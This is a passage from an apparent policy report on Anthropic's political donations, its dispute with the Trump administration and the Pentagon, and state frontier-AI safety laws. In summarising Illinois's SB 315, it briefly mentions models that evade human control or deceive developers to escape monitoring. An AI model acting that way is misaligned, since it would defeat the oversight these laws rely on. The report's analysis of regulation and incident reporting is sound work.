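The objection is weaker if the group would have done little public education without Anthropic, because the gift then paid for new work. The gift could still have raised the limit on the group's election spending, but a higher limit only matters if the group has enough unrestricted money to reach the old one. In April, Transformer raised concerns about a shortage of such money and suggested that the network might be "a paper tiger".

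That shortage had eased by the summer. Fortune (2026) reported that PACs favouring AI safety rules, including those tied to Public First Action, had spent nearly $28 million by late June, while opposing groups had spent $22 million. Other donors had given Public First Action about three times as much as Anthropic had, and people also gave directly to the PACs, so these totals do not show that Anthropic's gift freed the money.

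Anthropic replies that it gave "exclusively in support of" the group's mission to educate the public on AI policy and promote safe and responsible AI. This answers the charge that the company pays for campaign advertisements, but not the concern about the donation's effect on other donors' money. Public First Action could help settle the matter by publishing how much of its income it may spend on elections. Its spokesperson did not answer when Transformer asked.

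### The anonymous donors

The restriction also made the group's anonymous donors more important, since they must have supplied the $5.5 million or more that had reached its super PACs by April. According to Transformer, Public First Action was then the only 501(c)(4) AI group known to be financing super PACs this way.

Of the money the group said it had raised by the end of June, more than $60 million came from donors other than Anthropic. Carson has said these donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, but he has not named them. Anthropic disclosed its own gifts, though the law did not require it to.

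Transformer criticised this secrecy in a group that campaigns for transparency, but noted that AI companies and political groups disclose information for different purposes. AI companies publish safety information so that others can judge whether their products are dangerous, while donor lists help voters spot corruption and see who is trying to persuade them. A person can consistently think safety disclosure is more urgent, but donor disclosure matters here too because some donors may have a financial interest in the rules the group promotes. Voters cannot tell whether its donors include investors in Anthropic or competitors hoping to shape the same laws.

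Leading the Future's PACs name their donors, but two of them, American Mission and Think Big, face a complaint about their spending. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center alleged to the FEC that they had hidden how they spent their money by paying through shell companies (Campaign Legal Center, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). If the allegation is correct, voters could not see who received the money.

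### Advertising and the White House framework

Public First Action's advertising has received much more coverage than its lobbying or polling. Its New Jersey campaign began on 23 February. Currier (2026), in *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz*, quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that the advertisement opened with pictures of AI-generated women smiling on social media and warned residents that Congress could leave them vulnerable to harm from AI. The advertisement appears to have been part of the campaign that praised Gottheimer.

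Gottheimer criticised the White House's legislative framework on 20 March, the day it appeared. He objected that it "broadly blocks state AI laws" and called it "a half-measure", but welcomed its provisions on child safety and energy costs (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework*, 2026). His position was close to Public First Action's, but the group's advertisement deserves little credit for that, since the group had chosen to praise him as someone who already supported safeguards.

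Carson was harsher, calling the framework "Mad Max for the AI industry", but he was speaking as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group he leads. According to MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, that group objected that the plan would protect AI companies from liability and create a federal "sandbox", a programme that would exempt them from some federal regulations. Carson's statement is not evidence of how Public First Action used Anthropic's money.

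In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republican lawmakers who had backed safeguards. More than $7 million was for advertisements featuring Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Supporting Republicans makes sense for a group fighting preemption, because the White House needed Republican votes to pass it. Hawley had already spoken out against the 2025 attempt to put preemption in the defence bill. His Senate term runs until January 2031, so the advertisements about him were aimed more at influencing policy than at the midterms.

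### How the gift compared with Leading the Future's money

Anthropic's first $20 million was 16 per cent of the $125 million that Leading the Future planned to spend in 2026. It was less than the $25 million that Andreessen Horowitz and its two co-founders gave Leading the Future in the first quarter, as Axios reported. These comparisons understate Leading the Future's advantage, because most of its money could go directly into campaigns.

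Build American AI, Leading the Future's own 501(c)(4), had announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI policy in November 2025. Anthropic's gift was twice as large and could pay for the same kind of work. Public First Action soon faced another opponent, Innovation Council Action, which planned to spend $100 million. Taylor Budowich, Trump's former deputy chief of staff, leads the group. It intended to score members of Congress on their support for the president's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back or oppose, according to Axios.

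Public First Action's fundraising grew quickly. Carson said in February that his side had raised nearly $50 million, and in April that the 501(c)(4) had more than $50 million in hand. On 30 June the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, a period that included the New York primary Bores lost. Axios reported that the group's organisers credited a backlash against industry-funded attacks on candidates who favoured regulation. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing more by then. The totals are the group's own, and FEC filings cannot confirm them in full.

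In May, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC, the network's bipartisan super PAC. The contractor ban applies to Anthropic but does not prevent its employees from giving. *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (Washington Examiner, 2026) pointed out that the super PAC could therefore use his gift to support or attack candidates.

Other employees also gave, but reports differ on how much. The Washington Examiner reported that five of them gave more than $2 million in total. Bloomberg reported just over $2.2 million from those five and Amodei together, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

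| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Can it pay for campaign advertising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public First Action | $20 million | No |
| Dario Amodei, May 2026 | Public First PAC | $1 million | Yes |
| Five other Anthropic employees, disclosed in July 2026 | Public First PAC | About $1.2 million or more than $2 million, depending on the report | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Public First Action | $20 million | No |

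Anthropic announced its second $20 million donation on 21 July. Its main new reason was the power of its own models. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had released the model only to selected defenders so that they could fix the flaws first. It warned that attackers with similar models could threaten hospitals and the electricity grid.

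Anthropic wanted the gift to raise "the salience of this urgent policy debate", and called on "policymakers and candidates" to propose measures against the risks. It could therefore hope to influence what candidates promised, even though it barred the use of its money to elect them. The press described the recipient and the terms more carefully this time. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI* (2026) called the recipient a lobbying organisation, and Axios (2026) reported the restriction on using the money in elections.

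The second gift took Public First Action's fundraising past $100 million, by its own count. Leading the Future and its affiliates had claimed more than $140 million in April, although the Washington Examiner found only $75 million in the main super PAC's filings. On 30 June, Public First Action's three super PACs held about $1.8 million in total, while Leading the Future held $31 million, so their strength in the autumn campaigns would depend largely on how much more the 501(c)(4) could give them.

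## Anthropic and the Trump administration, October 2025 to December 2026

The White House was publicly attacking Anthropic four months before the company gave money to Public First Action. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). A month later Sacks helped lead the attempt to block state AI laws through the defence bill.

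### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks meant a particular version, in which an established company campaigns for rules that it can afford and younger rivals cannot. A law might cost every AI developer $5 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, for example. That would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at $7 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. Fear is part of the charge because legislators are more likely to pass such a law if they believe AI is dangerous.

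Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a longer reply on 21 October, which pointed to Anthropic's defence work and its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He wrote that the company had opposed only "a single proposed amendment" in the president's tax bill, the ten-year moratorium. He preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, so Anthropic had supported California's SB 53.

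Amodei made the disagreement look smaller than it was by emphasising a single amendment, since he went on to defend SB 53 and criticise chip sales to China. Still, he and Sacks both wanted a national standard, though they disagreed about how strict it should be and what states could do until Congress wrote one.

### Whom the rules would bind

Whether the charge is fair depends on which companies the rules cover. According to Amodei, SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect start-ups.

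SB 53 imposes no requirements on start-ups that only build on another company's model. A young company that trains its own frontier model would not have to publish safety protocols until its revenue passed $500 million, when it could easily pay for the work. The requirement falls mainly on Anthropic and its biggest competitors, so it would be a poor way to keep small rivals out of the market.

Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This argument is less convincing because it holds for companies that buy Claude, but Sacks's theory is about companies that might train a competing model.

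Sacks's claim about the "state regulatory frenzy" is the weakest part of his charge. Most state AI laws did not concern frontier models, and legislators did not need Anthropic's persuasion to ban sexual deepfakes.

The charge could become stronger if governments gain the power to block releases of very dangerous models, which Anthropic was requesting by July 2026. Delaying a release costs a company far more than publishing a document. Anthropic could rely on income from its existing products while it waited for approval, but a new company with one model and a year's funding might not survive. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting thresholds that exempt small developers, though a small developer can also build a dangerous model.

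### The quarrel over chips

Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about selling advanced AI chips to China. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to restrict chip exports, Semafor reported. When the AI Action Plan appeared that July, Anthropic welcomed its support for data centres and energy permits but called for "strict export controls". But the administration allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to resume some sales to China that summer.

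In his October reply, Amodei argued that the real threat to America's lead was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips", not a state law that applied only to the largest companies. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in chip controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. But Amodei wrote that the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled firms.

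This quarrel was connected to the donation because export controls are one of Public First Action's priorities. It had little to do with preemption, since export policy is already federal. In December 2025 Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified about competition with China before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Pete Ricketts. Chhabra's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) is the written version of that testimony. Two months after the hearing, Ricketts was among the first politicians Public First Action's network chose to promote.

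### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

The most damaging conflict was over military uses of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024 under terms that forbade some applications. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed.

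Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without restrictions. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

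On 26 February, Amodei refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, but wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's request.

Trump responded the next day by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told CBS, "We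 are patriotic Americans".

Anthropic told the court that the blacklisting could cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars, far more than the $20 million it had given to Public First Action.

### Two courts reach different results

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One law, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

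| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation under the 2010 law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Early ruling | Judge blocked the measures on 26 March | Judges declined on 8 April to suspend the designation |
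| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Later status | The government's appeal against the March ruling was on hold in August | Anthropic's request for a rehearing was undecided on 20 November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also ruled that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the 2010 law, which does not allow him to stop contractors from dealing with a company on unrelated work.

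The Pentagon's case depended on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. But the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the military had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Michael had also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found it hard to reconcile that email with Michael's description of an unacceptable security threat.

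The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon much more deference. In April it declined to suspend the designation, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

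At the oral argument in May, Katsas had worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern applies to every large AI model, so the reason for singling out Anthropic must be distrust of the company itself. The best defence of that distrust came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the military faces uncertainty when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allows, but a poor reason to punish a boot supplier for using Claude.

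While both rulings stand, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider ban on commercial dealings remain blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the September decision, arguing that it gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

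### Mythos changes the tone

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make its Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive".

Around the same time, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, began preparing rules for them to use the model. In February, Trump had written of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". NASA and the National Security Agency started deploying the model, Anthropic's newest, according to news reports cited in the district court's order. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which was defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in court at the time.

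The administration also began to take more interest in checking frontier models. Shortly before 4 June, Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary system for evaluating them and giving the government early access, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Mythos could find flaws in every major operating system, which gave officials a practical reason to see new models early. The timing suggests that Mythos influenced the order, though the system was for frontier models generally.

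The order resembled OpenAI's March 2025 proposal for voluntary federal testing, but it did not include the proposed relief from state rules, which only Congress could grant. It also did not meet Public First Action's condition for accepting preemption, because developers could decline to take part and the safeguards did not come from Congress.

The administration's relations with Anthropic improved unevenly. It placed export controls on the company's models, restricting their supply to foreign customers, then lifted the controls by mid-July. Anthropic had long wanted limits on the sale of other companies' chips, but these controls applied to its own products.

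### Trump's position in autumn 2026

The argument over how fast to develop AI resumed in September, when Amodei published an essay calling on the leading companies to slow down. He warned that rapid advances now posed an existential threat to society, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Trump answered on 13 September that AI needed strong leadership rather than regulation, according to 630 KHOW's *President Trump Dismisses AI Safety Concerns* (2026). He predicted that the technology would do "more good than bad", Hagstrom (2026) reported in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*. At the United Nations on 22 September, he promised to encourage AI rather than rein it in, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

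A week later Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. His later remarks are easy to misread because researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, whereas Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. In early November he wrote that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and would work with states that wanted to become "RICH" from it (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*).

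In that post, Trump endorsed the AI industry, not a plan to build machines that surpass humans. His spokesperson Liz Huston likewise defended the new name by calling the United States "the world leader in Super Intelligence". Trump was also writing about investment, at a time when data centres were being criticised for their use of electricity and water, so his friendly words to the states do not show that he had accepted their AI laws.

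By 29 November Trump was saying that the term "super intelligence" would be mandatory in the United States, according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. His September order binds only federal agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*.

Although Trump opposed regulation, he was open to government involvement in the AI industry. By early June, administration officials had reportedly discussed buying shares in major AI companies. According to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Trump told TIME around 1 October that the government might take stakes in the two companies, and threatened penalties for AI agents that go rogue. In February he had promised that the government would never do business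 with Anthropic again.

### How much of the conflict concerned preemption or the donation?

Sacks's attack is the most clearly connected to preemption, because he blamed Anthropic for state regulation shortly before he campaigned to block such regulation. But he could not have been reacting to the donation, which Anthropic made four months after the attack.

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic 15 days after the company announced its gift. That timing looks more suspicious, but the dispute over Claude's military uses was older. The Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use in the autumn, and Hegseth had made that demand general policy in January. Trump and Hegseth did not mention the donation, state laws or preemption in their posts of 27 February. None of the reasons Lin quoted from Michael's memo concerned those subjects either. On the day Anthropic announced the gift, Amodei discussed military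 AI and surveillance in an interview with the *New York Times*, which the Pentagon put in the file supporting its decision.

Lin concluded that officials had not given their real reasons for the blacklisting, but the motive she found was anger at Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's contract demands. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused to lift its restrictions. In their April order, the D.C. Circuit judges also identified Anthropic's refusal as "the impetus for the determination", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The two courts disagreed about whether the blacklisting was legal, but both traced it to the contract dispute.

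In a memo to employees on 27 February, which later leaked, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it supported AI regulation, had not supported Trump and kept its limits on military use. His opinion deserves some weight because he had dealt with Pentagon officials for months, but he was an angry party to the dispute and was guessing at their motives.

There is also little sign that the administration's legal campaign against state AI laws was aimed at Anthropic. The Justice Department is known to have intervened against laws in Colorado and Minnesota, but not against SB 53, the law Anthropic had openly supported. The donation may have hardened some officials' dislike of the company, but no official explanation for the blacklisting cites it. The blacklisting did not deter Anthropic from giving again. It announced its second $20 million for Public First Action on 21 July,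 while both court cases were still pending.

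## State legislatures in 2025 and 2026: what Anthropic and OpenAI each supported

While Congress and the White House were trying to stop states from regulating AI, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models. A federal ban on state rules for AI development would affect these three laws most. Anthropic and OpenAI both came to support laws of this kind, but OpenAI wants other states to copy the existing laws, while Anthropic wants them to go further.

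### Three laws with one design

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the law was the state's second attempt to regulate the largest AI developers, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and reflects the findings of a report he had requested. Developers of frontier models must publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires a state department to recommend updates every year, according to the Governor of California (2025).

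New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter 2025 bill that would have barred the release of models posing an "unreasonable" risk, but the amended act is much closer to SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing "the same core regulatory template".

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
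|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties start above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
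| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes, from 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The deadlines and penalties for California and New York come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal proposals. The Illinois details come from the statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

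SB 315 mainly covers very large disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to self-harm.

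The duty to report incidents is wider. Developers must report a loss of control, or a theft of model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), if it injures or kills even one person. Even if nobody is harmed, they must also report a model that deceives them to escape their monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

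In its safety framework, a large developer explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes if so, and how it protects its model weights from theft. The developer sets its own danger thresholds, so it could choose lax ones. But it must follow the framework, and Illinois can fine it for breaking its own rules or misleading the public about them. The fines are small for companies of this size. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for Anthropic or OpenAI.

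Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. In Illinois they must report serious incidents and publish a short report on each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. Few companies are affected so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that "only a handful" of models exceed the computing threshold, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

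### The Illinois audit

Illinois's yearly audit is the largest difference between the three laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it an obligation "with no analog in California or New York law". A large developer must hire an outside auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the company may require this to happen on its premises or forbid note-taking.

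The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer that followed a weak one exactly could pass even if its newest model was dangerous. But the auditor would catch a company that promised strict tests and skipped them, which outsiders can rarely detect.

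Illinois also barred its cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and in doing so its legislators accepted the case for uniform rules within the state. If a state agency finds that federal incident-reporting and audit requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, a developer can choose to follow the federal ones instead. The effect is similar to floor preemption, except that Illinois decides whether the federal rules are strong enough.

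### What a company must do differently in each state

Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and use them in an attack that injures people, and the developer learns of this on a Monday morning. The developer has until Thursday morning to report to New York and Illinois, and 15 days to report to California. It can send the same report to all three states on Thursday. If more people are in imminent danger, it must alert the authorities by Tuesday morning.

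A company can also publish one safety framework for California, New York and Illinois, and Illinois accepts the report on a new model as part of a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a release. In December 2025, Anthropic published a plan for complying with California's SB 53 that covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Illinois requires developers to address much the same dangers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to work out how the new duties can fit into their existing California and New York programmes.

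Developers must still handle some tasks separately for each state. New York and Illinois each require a current filing on who owns the company. In Illinois, a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more and pay a share of the cost of running the law. It can be fined $1,000 a day for failing to file. Illinois also requires summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months, and some of the published information must be machine-readable. The company must send monthly updates to any employee who anonymously raises a safety concern through its internal system.

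These tasks take time, but none of them prevents a company from obeying another state's law. The audit will probably cost much more, but a developer would have to pay for it even if Illinois were the only state with a frontier law. Objections to that cost are therefore about how strict Illinois is and have little to do with differences between the states.

### The Illinois liability bill

In spring 2026 Illinois legislators also considered the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have covered harms involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and those in which a model, without meaningful human intervention, did something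 that would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify for the protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a report on its risk assessments. A developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would not have qualified.

A developer might carelessly release a model with a faulty safety filter, and a terrorist might use the model to make a nerve agent that kills 150 people. Under the bill, the victims' families could have won damages from the developer only by proving at least recklessness, which is much harder to prove than negligence. The bill's liability shield would not have applied if the attack had killed 20 people and injured few others, because it covered only the worst disasters.

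Such a shield could keep one catastrophe from bankrupting a developer that had taken sensible precautions, and it would give companies a reason to publish their safety plans. But the bill set no minimum level of safety. Each developer would have written its own protocol, could have redacted parts of it, and would have had to include only a "high-level summary" of its tests and precautions. A developer could also have published nothing and lost only the shield.

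Under the bill, a developer with a similar protocol could have qualified by accepting the European Union's safety code for AI models or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. In an earlier letter, OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged California to treat developers as compliant with its rules on the same two grounds, according to the business news site PYMNTS. The bill would also have recognised compliance with another state's similar framework and stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Both clauses would have helped a company that wanted to follow a single set of rules.

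The bill would have given immunity to AI companies that reported on themselves. Anthropic's opposition is consistent with its wider argument in 2026 that governments could no longer rely on such self-reporting.

Illinois took the opposite approach in SB 315. The act gives victims no new right to sue, but it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", so they can still bring ordinary negligence claims.

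### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

Lehane calls OpenAI's broader plan for the states "reverse federalism". *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*, Gizmodo's summary of a Politico report, describes a state-by-state lobbying campaign to make the rules as favourable to the company as possible.

Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that states can create a national standard in practice by passing laws that "mirror one another", and that Congress can then adopt that standard. OpenAI had published a federal blueprint on 2 June that would codify the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

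Lehane wants state laws to share three elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He accepts that legislators often add other provisions to win votes, but warns that too many would create a patchwork and waste developers' resources, especially at start-ups. He also wants states to leave national-security risks and "highly technical reviews" to federal experts.

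OpenAI's position had changed considerably since March 2025, when it asked the federal government to free cooperating companies from state rules on frontier models. Congress had since failed twice to preempt state AI laws, so the company had good reason to seek state rules it could accept. The proposal could still be a good one, because matching state laws would save developers effort and still bind them.

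The difficulty is deciding what the laws should match. Illinois departed from California and New York by requiring audits, yet Lehane treats audits as part of the common standard. If every state had copied SB 53, that standard would not include audits. His approach therefore depends on some states going further than others, at least until the rules reach a level that OpenAI considers sufficient.

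### Anthropic's push for stricter laws

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it, but said it preferred federal rules (Anthropic, 2025). The company also supported New York's AI law.

By 2026 Anthropic considered such laws inadequate. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that disclosure rules and self-reporting by companies were no longer enough for the most capable systems. Anthropic began urging states to adopt tougher rules, and the clearest test of that effort came in Massachusetts.

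On 24 July the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would require leading developers to let independent evaluators review the catastrophic risks of their frontier models at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would look for possible disasters that would kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. Their findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). A separate yearly review would check compliance, much like the Illinois audit.

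The evaluations would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, because evaluators would judge a model's dangers independently of the developer's guidelines. A company with lax guidelines could pass the yearly audit even if evaluators found its model dangerous.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. He prefers that states follow Illinois and said inconsistency between them "just means confusion".

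His argument about confusion is weaker, since a developer could satisfy both states by doing what each requires. OpenAI's warning about delay is more serious. The company argues that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the dangers legislators fear. A review on a fixed schedule would not necessarily hold up a release, but evaluators would need access to models and help from the safety staff who prepare new ones. The harm from delay would depend on how long each review took, and no state has tried such a review.

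Lehane's argument about expertise partly applies here too. Massachusetts would rely on outside organisations, so it would not need its own team of AI scientists. But private evaluators may lack the classified information that helps federal experts judge whether a model's advice on biological weapons is dangerous.

The proposal may never become law. The House version of the economic bill, which passed 148 to 2 on 8 July, contained no rules on frontier AI, nor did Governor Maura Healey's original plan. Negotiators from the two chambers had been working on a joint text since 30 July and had not finished by 3 December. The bill will lapse if they don't agree before the session ends on 5 January 2027, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

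### Is there a patchwork for frontier developers?

The laws have converged on published frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes "signs of an emerging consensus" in state bills that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, including proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts. The three laws passed so far do not conflict in any important way, though supporters of preemption could reasonably warn in 2025, before these laws passed, that frontier developers might face conflicting state rules.

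States differ more on who should check the companies. Illinois requires yearly audits, California and New York require none, and Massachusetts may add evaluations three times a year. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

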